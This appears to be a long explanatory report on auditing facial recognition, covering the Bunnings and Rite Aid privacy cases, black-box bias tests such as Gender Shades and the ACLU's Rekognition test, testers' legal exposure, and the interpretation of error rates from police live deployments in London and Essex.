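The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the national privacy regulator, found against Bunnings in November 2024. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the main findings: customers had not consented, the signs were unclear and sometimes missing, staff lacked training, and the company had no clear policy on managing the data. The Privacy Commissioner also found that scanning everyone was disproportionate to the problem of theft and violence. The case covered 62 shops between 2018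 and 2021, which CHOICE could not have established from signs and a privacy policy.

Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal and won in part on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). The tribunal held that Bunnings could scan customers without their consent for the limited purpose of fighting serious retail crime and protecting people in its shops. According to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, the tribunal gave weight to repeat offenders and to the size and layout of the shops, and noted that many of the goods on sale could be used as weapons. CHOICE had argued that ordinary CCTV would be enough.

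The tribunal agreed with the regulator and CHOICE on other points. It found that Bunnings had not properly notified its customers and should have carried out a formal risk assessment, and that even momentarily capturing someone's face counts as collection. The Privacy Commissioner did not appeal and called the ruling "a useful case study, rather than a green light" for other retailers.

The tribunal also heard evidence on errors, which CHOICE had raised only as a risk. Bunnings' system sometimes produced false matches, but staff reviewed and discarded them, according to InDaily's *Bunnings hails landmark victory over use of facial tech* (2026). Rite Aid had also told its staff to check matches. A policy of human review is therefore weak evidence of safety until somebody has checked how reviewers handled the alerts.

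### Who was looking first

In all three cases, outside groups made the practice public before any regulator acted against the company. The dates mostly fit a pattern in which outsiders discover problems and regulators then use their legal powers to prove them, but regulators were more closely involved than that pattern suggests.

Axios' *Rite Aid faces 5-year facial recognition ban* (2023) reported that Rite Aid said it had stopped using facial recognition before the FTC began investigating it. The company announced this in July 2020, after Reuters had sent it the findings. But Rite Aid had already been under an FTC data security order since November 2010, about two years before the first cameras went up. The order required regular outside assessments of how the company protected personal information, and the FTC could ask to see its compliance documents. This oversight did not bring the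 cameras to public attention in eight years. The state agency that received Jackson-Stankunas's complaint in 2016 also had a lead, but it told him the matter was outside its remit and directed him to another office.

The FTC didn't mention Reuters in its announcement of the case. The timing makes it likely that the article prompted the investigation, but the published record doesn't prove it.

The link is much clearer in Australia. CHOICE published its findings on 15 June 2022 and complained to the regulator nine days later. On 12 July, the OAIC (2022) opened investigations into Bunnings and Kmart and said that they followed CHOICE's report. Besides the Clearview ruling, the regulator had already decided in 2021 that the convenience chain 7-Eleven broke privacy law by taking customers' faceprints, and that notices outside its shops did not amount to consent. CHOICE based its complaint on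 both decisions, applying the legal standard they had set to more companies that might be breaching it.

Clearview fits the pattern least well. The British and Australian regulators did open a joint investigation about six months after Hill's article, but the documents that led to the article came from a public body, and in Illinois the outside group enforced the law itself.

Three well-known cases can't show how often outsiders find a problem before regulators do, because an investigation that finds nothing rarely becomes famous. Official case titles don't help much either. The Australian regulator labels both the 7-Eleven and Bunnings cases "Commissioner initiated", even though it opened the Bunnings case after CHOICE's report.

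Publicity changed the retailers' behaviour much faster than the law did. The Good Guys paused their trial soon after CHOICE's article. Bunnings and Kmart carried on at first, even with an investigation open, but had paused by 25 July 2022, according to CHOICE's *Woolworths, Coles, Aldi* (2022). That was less than six weeks after the article, and the first legal finding took another 28 months. The pressure also led Bunnings to pause a practice that the tribunal later held did not require customers' consent, provided Bunnings told them about it. The regulator ruled against Kmart in August 2025, and Kmart's challenge is due to be heard in early 2027.

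## Testing a vendor's product without its cooperation

Records and shop visits can show who uses facial recognition, but finding out how often the software is wrong usually requires running it. In a black-box test, the tester gives a product pictures of known people and checks its answers, without seeing the code or the photographs the vendor trained it on. The vendor doesn't have to agree to the test, but the tester needs some way to use the product. The best-known tests all used software that anyone could rent online.

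### Designing the test

Testers need pictures for which they already know the right answer. If the product identifies people, they need to search for people who are in the gallery, to see how often the software misses them, and for people who aren't, to see how often it matches them to someone else. Testers who run only the second kind of search can't tell good software from software with a threshold so high that it never matches anybody.

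The pictures also limit what the results can show. If the software fails on sharp, well-lit portraits, the vendor can't blame the photography. But success on those portraits is only weak evidence that the software will work on blurred stills from a shop camera.

Testers then balance the groups they want to compare. If a test uses 950 white men and 50 Black women, software that gets every man right and half of the women wrong has an overall error rate of only 2.5%. Each group also has to be fairly large. As a rule of thumb, if software makes no mistakes on a group, its true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of people tested, or 1% for a group of 300.

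Testers should choose the settings before they see the results. Otherwise, they could pick whichever threshold makes the product look worst. Ideally, they should report results at several thresholds, including the default, the one the vendor recommends and the one the deployer uses. Vendors can update online products at any time, so testers also need to record the version and the date.

Before publishing, many testers tell the vendor what they found. Security researchers have long done this with software flaws, giving the maker a fixed period to repair the problem. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a similar system for machine learning flaws and adds a step in which somebody rules on whether a reported flaw is valid. That step would be useful for facial recognition, because vendors often respond to a bad result by disputing how the tester set up the software.

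### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) made the method famous. It tested three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, that labelled faces as male or female. Megvii's product is called Face++. Joy Buolamwini worked at the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru at Microsoft.

The researchers first examined two existing sets of test photographs. About 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin, and darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% of the first set. So they built their own set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and the portraits were public and free to reuse.

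A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers grouped the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". They labelled each person's sex from names, titles and appearance. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the new set and lighter-skinned men 30%.

Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017. The table gives the share of faces each product labelled with the wrong sex.

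| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%, so Face++ and IBM did only moderately better than guessing on darker-skinned women.

Most of the lighter-skinned people in the set were European, and the European portraits tended to be sharper and better posed. To check whether this explained the gap, the researchers looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were of similar quality. Microsoft's product got 24% of the darker-skinned women wrong and made no mistakes on anyone else. That makes photo quality an unlikely explanation, although the South African set had only about 27 lighter-skinned women, too few to say much about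 them. The researchers also cautioned that skin colour itself might not be the cause. The people in the set could also have differed from those in the vendors' training photographs in face shape, or in how men and women present themselves.

These tests measured how well software labels a face male or female, not how well it identifies people. Such software doesn't compare a face with a gallery of others, so its mistakes can't produce a false match. The results gave people a good reason to test identification for similar gaps, but a 35% error rate here doesn't mean that police software would misidentify 35% of Black women. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) still listed the confusion of face "analysis" with "recognition" among the faults of public reporting on the subject.

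### Testing the same companies again

On 19 December 2017, Buolamwini sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The New York Times reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018. IBM released a new version of its product 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Megvii followed after about six months.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same portraits. Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%, Face++'s from 34.5% to about 4%, and IBM's from 34.7% to 17%. Error rates on lighter-skinned men had little room to fall. Overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies hadn't narrowed the gap by making the software worse for everyone else.

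Raji and Buolamwini also tested products from Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos, neither of which had been part of the first study. Amazon's product misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, while neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. They presented the contrast with the companies named in the first study as evidence that publicly naming companies makes them fix their products.

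There is strong evidence that the study prompted the three named companies to improve their products. All of them released better versions within seven months, the biggest gains were for the group the study had highlighted, and IBM and Microsoft mentioned the study when they announced their updates. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they might have improved just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers also chose them deliberately, Amazon because it was selling to police and Kairos because it had publicly responded to the first study.

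A vendor can also do well on a test it has seen without getting much better in general. The researchers kept their portraits private until the retest, but they had described the set in enough detail for a company to build its own copy, and IBM did. On that copy, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17% in the retest. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer. The retest also left out any face the software failed to detect, which could make a product that often misses darker faces look more accurate than it is.

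To fix the gap, IBM built a more varied set of training faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Those people had licensed their pictures for reuse but had never agreed to help train facial recognition.

### Twenty-eight members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested identification in July 2018, using Rekognition, the facial recognition product Amazon was selling to police. Snow (2018) reports in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* that the group loaded 25,000 public arrest photographs into Rekognition and searched them with a photograph of every member of Congress. It left the match threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. The software matched 28 members with arrest photographs of other people. The test cost $12.33, and an independent expert checked the results, according to the ACLU of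 Northern California.

The false positive identification rate across the 535 searches was about 5%, or 1 in 19. But each search compared one member of Congress with a gallery of 25,000 people, so the software made more than 13 million comparisons and got about 1 in 480,000 wrong. The rate per search matters more to the person in the picture, and it rises as the gallery grows. If the chance of error in each comparison stayed the same, a gallery of 250,000 would produce a false match for about four in ten members of Congress.

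Eleven of the 28 were people of colour (39%), compared with about 20% of Congress. Chance would produce a gap that large only one or two times in a hundred. That is reasonable evidence of a difference, but its size is very uncertain because there were so few errors. The test also included no one the software should have found, so it couldn't measure how many correct matches Rekognition would make.

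### The argument about the threshold

Amazon objected to the 80% setting. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) reported that a spokesperson called it acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but said the company guided police to use at least 95%. Within about a day, Amazon was recommending 99% in a blog post, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Amazon also repeated the search for members of Congress at 99% with a larger gallery and got no false matches.

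The objection was partly fair, because a single result at the default setting doesn't show what the software does at a stricter one. The ACLU could have answered it in advance from a single run at 80%, because Rekognition gives a similarity score with each match. Those scores would have shown how many of the 28 matches were above 95% or 99%. But Amazon's result of no errors in 535 searches was less reassuring than it sounds, because by the rule of thumb above it is still consistent with a true rate of about 1 in 180.

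Amazon had also given police different advice. In June 2017, Amazon and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, published instructions for searching arrest photographs with the threshold at 85%, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test*. The sheriff's office was the only police customer Amazon had acknowledged.

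In early 2019, a reporter asked that office which threshold it used. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson replied, according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon's Face Recognition Tool Undermined*. The office's system returned the five closest faces no matter how low they scored, according to *About-Face*, a timeline of the dispute by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight. Amazon had helped design this arrangement.

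So the ACLU's setting was stricter than the one police were using. The sheriff's office used a looser setting because it treated the five faces as leads and barred investigators from acting on a lead alone. One of its slides, which the ACLU obtained through a records request, showed a correct match that had scored 96.03%. Investigators would not have seen that match with a 99% threshold.

Neither the ACLU's 28 false matches nor Amazon's zero can predict wrongful arrests in Oregon. With no threshold to filter the results, the risk depends on how often an investigator picks the wrong face, which neither test measured. To measure it, a tester would need to show real investigators candidate lists, some of which didn't include the right person.

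Amazon's position kept changing. After the Gizmodo article, an executive defended the sheriff's office by saying that humans reviewed every lead, and the company then published guidelines that again called for a 99% threshold, according to POGO. Amazon also complained that the ACLU and the MIT researchers had refused to publish their data and test settings. This was false of the MIT study, whose method had been public for about a year. An Amazon spokesperson told Gizmodo that police who ignored the 99% advice were not using the product irresponsibly. The company would not say whether it checked what thresholds its customers used.

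In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a federal law regulating it, and IBM left the business. Campaigners had been citing the tests for two years, but the timing suggests that the protests influenced these decisions more than the tests did.

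### Where accuracy by group stands now

NIST runs much larger tests than any campaign group could. It also treats the software as a black box, but vendors volunteer their algorithms for testing. To compare demographic groups, NIST searches for about 858,000 good-quality application photographs in a gallery of about 728,000 border photographs. The photographs cover eight groups: men and women born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, East Asia and South Asia. NIST updated its explanation of these results in December 2025.

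The best current algorithms are very accurate and are getting better at handling poor pictures, but most still show the kind of accuracy gaps between demographic groups that NIST found in 2019. The gaps are much larger for false matches than for missed matches. African and Asian people, women, the very young and the old generally get more false matches, though some algorithms are exceptions.

To compare algorithms, NIST sets each one's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who aren't in the gallery return a false match. It then applies the same threshold to everyone else. In one of NIST's examples, about 40% of such searches for East Asian women returned a false match, roughly 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women was nearly 4%, about 19 times as high. By contrast, one algorithm kept the rate for every group to no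 more than 0.6%, three times the rate for Eastern European women.

Part of the gap comes from the makeup of the gallery. It included 94,000 East Asian women and 28,000 Eastern European women, so a search for an East Asian woman had more than three times as many similar faces to match by mistake. Adjusting for this reduces the 200-fold gap to about 60-fold. The gallery included only 11,000 West African women, so the same adjustment widens their gap to about 50-fold.

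NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes missed matches largely to poor image quality, such as underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people, but false matches vary between groups even when the pictures are excellent. One likely reason is that vendors trained their software on few photographs of some groups. In a test using good portraits, Innovatrics' software wrongly matched about 1 in 72 pairs of different Nigerian women over 65, compared with about 1 in 16,000 pairs of different Polish men aged 20 to 35.

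Even much lower rates can produce many false matches when the software searches a large gallery. NIST gives a made-up example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The software wrongly matches 1 pair of women in 100,000 and 1 pair of men in 10 million. Multiplying each rate by the number of people of that sex in the gallery gives a false match in about 20% of searches for women who aren't in it, and in 0.8% of searches for men who aren't. In 1,000 such searches for each sex, that would be about 200 false matches for women and 8 for men, even though women make up only a fifth of the gallery. The calculation assumes that the software makes each comparison separately, which some products don't do.

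NIST advises setting the threshold based on the group with the highest false positive rate. A police force that did this would miss more of the people it was looking for in every group. It could also buy better software, since NIST found in 2019 that the search algorithms whose error rates differed least between groups were also among the most accurate.

NIST's results have limits for anyone investigating a particular police force. NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity and leaves out countries with a lot of recent immigration, such as Britain and the United States, so it has no figure for Black Londoners. Vendors also send NIST prototypes, and a force may be running a much older algorithm. Slides from 2026 by NIST's Patrick Grother show large, lasting gains in accuracy and list the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. An outside group therefore has to find out the exact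 version a force runs before it can use NIST's figures, usually through a records request.

### What can happen to the tester

Testers who rent a product online have to accept the vendor's terms. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Lawyers call such a ban a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. A tester who breaks the vendor's terms may lose the account or face a lawsuit for breach of contract.

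In the United States, testers also worried about prison. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed "authorized access", and some prosecutors and courts had read this to include breaking a website's terms of use. In 2016, researchers challenged the law with the ACLU's help. They wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fake job seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking the sites' terms would not by itself make their research a crime. The judge then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The decision did not bind other courts.

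In June 2021, the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States*. A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The court ruled six to three that he had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database, even though not for that purpose. By that reasoning, a customer who pays for a facial recognition product and tests it for bias is unlikely to be committing a crime just because the vendor objects to the purpose. But the court left open whether a contract can put part of a system off limits, or whether only a technical barrier such as a password can. Testers who get around a block or use someone else's login are at much greater legal risk.

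In May 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy defines that research in terms of security flaws, so a test for racial bias may not qualify. Neither this policy nor the two rulings stops a company from suing for breach of contract, so some researchers want AI companies to promise a safe harbour for good-faith testers. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also makes unauthorised access a crime, and Parliament passed it without a defence for research in the public interest.

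The studies of Microsoft, IBM, Megvii and Amazon carried fairly little legal risk, because the testers used the products much as any paying customer would. Fewer products can now be tested this way. In 2022, Microsoft withdrew the feature that labelled faces male or female and began to require new customers to apply for access to its facial recognition. Both changes were meant to prevent misuse, but they also mean that nobody could now repeat *Gender Shades* on Microsoft's product. Many police systems, including Clearview's, were never on open sale. Official testers such as the National Physical Laboratory can examine police systems because the authorities give them access, but an outside group usually can't get a copy to test.

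## Measuring errors in live street deployments

Outside groups can still count the mistakes live facial recognition makes while police use it in the street. Their figures come from four kinds of source.

| Source | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Alert logs, published or requested | Alerts, stops and arrests across many deployments | Wanted people the cameras missed, and wrong alerts that police logged as correct |
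| Watching from the street | Stops, how officers treat people, who is walking past | Alerts that officers dismiss, and the result of most identity checks |
| Negotiated access to the control room | How officers judge each alert | Wanted people the cameras missed, and any deployment the force keeps closed |
| Volunteers on the watchlist | The share of listed people the system finds | How officers treat real suspects, and errors too rare for a small test |

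Only the tests with volunteers can measure how often the cameras miss someone, because when a wanted person walks past undetected, there is no alert to log or police stop to observe.

### Were 98% of the alerts wrong?

In May 2018, Big Brother Watch published figures it had obtained through freedom of information requests. The Metropolitan Police's cameras had produced 102 false matches and two correct ones, as The Herald reported, so 98% of the alerts were wrong. For South Wales Police, 2,451 of 2,685 alerts were wrong, or 91%. The London alerts came from three events, according to The Washington Times (2018): the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016 and 2017, and the Remembrance Sunday ceremony in 2017. Police arrested neither of the two people the system correctly matched, one of whom was no longer wanted.

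The Metropolitan Police replied, "We do not consider these as false positive matches", because officers checked each alert. This is a reasonable way to count harm to the public, since nobody gets stopped if an officer dismisses the alert, but it doesn't measure how well the software works. The checks also missed some mistakes. At the 2017 carnival, police stopped at least five wrongly flagged people and made them prove who they were.

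Other critics wanted to divide the errors by the number of faces scanned, not the number of alerts, according to Fussey and Murray (2019) in *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. If the cameras had scanned 100,000 faces at the three events, for example, 102 false alerts would be an error rate of about 0.1%.

In a February 2020 deployment at Oxford Circus, the system scanned 8,600 faces and raised seven false alerts and one correct one, according to Big Brother Watch (2023). So 87.5% of the alerts were false, and the system wrongly flagged about 0.08% of the faces it scanned.

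The 98% figure was accurate but depended heavily on one weekend, the 2017 carnival, which produced 95 of the 102 false alerts. Outside the carnival, the force had seven false alerts and one correct one, too few to support a precise percentage. After the carnival, the force switched to software that was reportedly more accurate.

Big Brother Watch's running table of the force's results listed 150 false alerts and 27 correct ones from 2016 to May 2023, a false alert share of 85%. But only three of the 19 alerts from January 2022 onwards were false, so the running total, though a fair summary of the whole period, was a poor guide to the cameras' recent performance.

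Some of those 16 alerts recorded as correct may have been wrong. Big Brother Watch's observers saw people trigger an alert and walk on without being stopped. The force sometimes logged these matches as true without confirming them, and the log did not show that they were unconfirmed.

### Why a rare target means more false alarms

Even accurate software can raise mostly false alerts when few passers-by are on the watchlist, as the government's laboratory figures suggested. Suppose that 100,000 people pass a camera that spots 90% of those on the watchlist and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others. It will raise about ten false alerts regardless of how many people on the watchlist pass, but the number of correct alerts will depend on how many do.

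| Listed people who walk past | Correct alerts | False alerts | False alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 10 | 1% |

The software is equally good in every row. Let *q* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *h* the share of those people the system spots, and *f* the false positive identification rate. The false alert share is *f*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *q*) + *hq*]. Better software can raise *h* and lower *f*, but *q* depends on where police park the van and whom they put on the list.

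A 2026 trial in London shows the same effect. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy stations and got one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The rate of false alerts per face scanned was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's in 2024–25. But the trial's only alert was false, whereas about 0.5% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were, because that force also had about 2,000 correct alerts.

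A single error is too few to establish a rate, so the station cameras' true error rate may have been several times higher or lower than the trial suggests. Big Brother Watch called the trial's figures "laughable". That is a fair criticism of the trial's usefulness, because police scanned a third of a million faces and found no wanted people, but this result isn't evidence that the software was unusually inaccurate. The counts also can't show whether any wanted people passed through the stations, because the cameras could have missed them.

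### Inside the control room

Logs seldom record why an officer believed a wrong match, but Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, watched officers decide whether to believe matches. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments between 2016 and 2019, and Fussey observed the last six, two each in Stratford, Soho and Romford. His colleague Daragh Murray led the legal analysis.

The researchers joined officers in the control room, attended briefings and debriefings, and read the documents the force gave them. The force refused none of their interview requests. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, says that the force commissioned the study, but Fussey and Murray say that a public research council funded their work. The researchers and the force's own evaluators agreed on a common set of alert statistics, so that any later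 argument would be about how to interpret the numbers. The researchers also sent the force a draft and offered it a right of reply, which it declined.

The cameras raised 46 alerts, and Fussey and Murray analysed 42 of them. They left out three from before the street teams were in place and a repeat alert for someone who had walked past twice. Officers dismissed 16 of the 42 as not credible and tried to stop the people flagged by the other 26, but lost four, mostly in the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

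These six deployments have produced at least four different error rates.

| What counts as an error | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| An alert that officers dismissed, the definition used in a study of South Wales Police | 16 of 42 alerts | 38% |
| A stop of the wrong person | 14 of 22 stops | 64% |
| An alert that nobody confirmed as correct, the figure in press reports | 34 of 42 alerts | 81% |
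| A false alert, compared with all faces scanned, the force's preferred measure | Not broken down | 0.1% |

The 81% is an upper limit because nobody checked the identities of the 16 people whom officers dismissed or the four they lost. If the software had been right about all 20, only 14 of the 42 alerts (33%) would have been wrong. The real figure is probably much closer to 81% than to 33%, because some mismatches, such as a difference in age or sex, are obvious. Still, Fussey and Murray called the eight matches "verifiably correct" and warned readers not to assume that the rest were wrong.

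Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner, complained that the report's tone was "negative and unbalanced", according to Thompson. He added that the deployments had succeeded in finding wanted offenders, and some of the deployments had done so.

The stops also tested the force's 2018 statement that its officers' checks made up for the software's mistakes. The checks removed at least some false matches. But when officers judged a match good enough to act on and managed to check the person's identity, they were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time.

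Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". Officers did not dismiss a single alert until almost halfway through the third deployment the researchers observed. Whenever control room staff radioed a description to the street team while still discussing the match, the team tried to stop the person. At the second Romford deployment, officers in the street could see the alerts on handheld devices. They often overruled control room decisions not to stop someone, but they never overruled a decision to make a stop.

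Better software may not make it easier for human reviewers to catch false matches. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026), a study funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, links reviewers' success to the algorithm and its security settings. One plausible reason is that better software makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain involve people who really do look alike. A police force therefore can't assume that a review process that worked with one product will work with the next.

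The researchers also saw problems that error rates don't measure. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so the software correctly recognised people whose serious cases the courts had already dealt with. Police then arrested them for lesser offences that would probably not have put them on the list. At the first Romford deployment, police made eight arrests, but only two resulted from an alert by the van's cameras. Four began when officers became suspicious of people who hid their faces or avoided the cameras. The deployment ended early because so many officers were busy with arrests.

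Observers from Big Brother Watch and another civil liberties group, Liberty, were outside at almost every deployment. They publicised the case of a man in Romford whom police fined £90 after he covered part of his face. Silkie Carlo, Big Brother Watch's director, said police had goaded him, while police said he had become aggressive and abusive. One of the researchers watched unreleased media footage, which showed the confrontation escalating and an officer photographing the man with a facial recognition device without any sign that he had agreed. No alert led to this stop, so a log of alerts would have left it out. But the observers' account alone was not enough to establish who had provoked whom.

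Negotiated access has its own limits. Fussey and Murray began work after the fourth deployment, too late to examine how the force had decided to hold the trials. They also could not count the wanted people the cameras missed.

### Volunteers in Chelmsford

The Metropolitan Police partly addressed that problem in its trials by putting its own officers and technical staff on a separate watchlist and having the system look for them. Berlin had tested the technology with a watchlist of volunteers, which also avoids treating the public as both research subjects and suspects. Karen Yeung, a University of Birmingham professor who has compared police trials, thinks street testing can teach police a lot. But in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards*, she says that past trials ignored the technology's wider effects on people.

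Essex Police commissioned a test from the University of Cambridge. In early 2025, 188 paid actors walked past the force's camera vans in Chelmsford during live deployments. The system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist at the force's usual threshold of 55 out of 100, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. False matches were very rare. The force could have learned from its own logs that few innocent people set off alerts, but not that the system might be missing about half of the people on the watchlist.

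The system was better at identifying men than women, and significantly better at identifying Black participants than others. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, pointed out that an offender on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught if they were Black. This is unequal treatment even though everyone in the comparison is an offender, because white offenders get away more often.

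The system misidentified only six people, but four of them were Black, compared with one in four participants. Chance alone would produce four or more out of six about 4% of the time, and the Cambridge team said that chance was unlikely to be the whole explanation. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a summary for the public, nevertheless says that neither of its two studies found evidence that the algorithm "disproportionately or excessively falsely identifies individuals". That statement is defensible about excessive errors, but its denial of any evidence of disproportionate ones is hard to reconcile with the Cambridge result.

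### Why the second study disagreed

The other study, the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), tested the same vendor's software on recorded video from five police deployments in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022. During those deployments, 401 actors and police cadets had walked through the crowds, usually ten times each. At a threshold of 55, the software identified them on 89% of their walks. The study found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups.

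The conditions probably explain much of the gap between 51% and 89%. The laboratory used watchlist photographs taken on the same day as the video, in even light and facing the camera, whereas police often have to use older pictures. The weather was bright, and the organisers had told the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached. When software finds almost everyone, its detection rates can also differ less between groups.

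The two studies disagreed less about ethnicity than their conclusions suggest. In the laboratory's results, Black men again had the highest identification rate, at 94%, and white men the lowest, at 86%. The laboratory compared all six combinations of sex and ethnicity in a single test and calculated that chance alone could produce differences this large about 15% of the time. That is too often to rule out chance, but it doesn't show that the groups were equal.

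However, by the laboratory's own margins of error, a gap as wide as the one between Black and white men would arise by chance only about once in 500 tests. That figure overstates the evidence because this was the widest gap among 15 possible pairs, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 3%. More Black volunteers also came on the day at Piccadilly Circus when the software did best overall, which would raise their average for reasons unrelated to ethnicity. The laboratory's results are compatible with the Cambridge finding but don't confirm it.

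The laboratory's conclusion about false alerts also needs careful interpretation. At a threshold of 55, there were only seven false alerts, from three people, so almost no difference between demographic groups could have been statistically significant. At 50, there were 21 false alerts, from ten people, and the differences were significant. The rate for Black women was 2.7%, while no white volunteer had a false alert. These rates come from a watchlist of 180,000 faces, far longer than police normally use, and would be about a hundred times lower with a list of 1,800.

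The Cambridge researchers suggested lowering the threshold, which could narrow the gap in correct matches. But in the laboratory's figures, most of the extra false alerts at a lower threshold involved Black people.

Essex Police paused deployments after receiving the Cambridge results, and the laboratory's report arrived three months after those results. In November, the force took both reports to an independent ethics committee, which advised it to bring the two teams together to work out why their findings differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025). The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. He advised against setting the match threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, and against setting it above 55 because the cameras would then miss more offenders.

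Taylor also considered a threshold of 51. He read the laboratory's data as showing that this would raise correct identifications by 1.7 percentage points and false alarms by 0.23 points, which he thought was not necessarily worthwhile. The false alarm figure appears to come from the 180,000-face watchlist. With a list of about 2,300 faces, which is typical for Essex, the increase would be closer to 0.003 points. That would still mean an extra false alert for roughly every 34,000 faces scanned, or about one every two deployments.

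The force resumed deployments in April 2026 with the same threshold as before, 55. The vendor, Corsight, said it had reduced the disparity in correct matches, and the system now rejected the poor-quality pictures that police blamed for their earlier false alerts. Both teams analysed the software before these changes, so neither study necessarily describes the version Essex now use.

### Reading a deployment log

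Essex Police had 173 alerts from 353,000 faces in their first 22 deployments after the pause, none of them false, according to a company announcement described in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. By the rule of thumb for tests without errors, the underlying share of false alerts could still be as high as three divided by 173, or 1.7%. Even that would be far lower than any share London recorded in its early trials.

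Essex Police also publish figures for each deployment, including alerts, interventions, arrests, faces seen and the size of the watchlist. This lets outsiders check the totals, some of which are inconsistent. The force says on its website that it had four false alerts in 76 deployments and "more than 108,000 faces". Jennings gives the same numbers of false alerts and deployments but counts 2,586,230 faces. The false positive rate is about 1 in 27,000 by the website's count and 1 in 650,000 by his.

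The website's number is probably wrong. Sixteen deployments in the log average about 17,600 faces each, and at that rate 76 deployments would scan more than a million. The same page puts the chance of a false alert at less than 0.2%, then restates this as under one in 57,000, which is about 0.002%. Both errors make the system look worse than it is, so there is no reason to suspect spin, but a journalist who copied either number would mislead readers.

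Another, more puzzling entry lists 15 alerts, all of them correct, and one incorrect intervention. Officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert, or someone may have typed the number in the wrong column. A records request for that one incident could show which happened, and the force could answer it much more easily than a request for every alert.

### What ten false alerts can prove

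Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 involved Black people. Officers did not stop four of the ten and spoke to each of the other six for less than five minutes. Shaun Thompson, who is suing the force over a mistaken stop, is not among the ten because he was flagged before that year began. The force said the number was very small and any imbalance was "not statistically significant". Big Brother Watch called the 80% share "disturbing", according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

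A sample of ten can be strong evidence if the imbalance is large enough. That depends on how many of the three million faces belonged to Black people. Black people made up 13.5% of London's population in the 2021 census, but police don't send cameras to a representative sample of streets. The table shows the probability of getting eight or more out of ten by chance alone.

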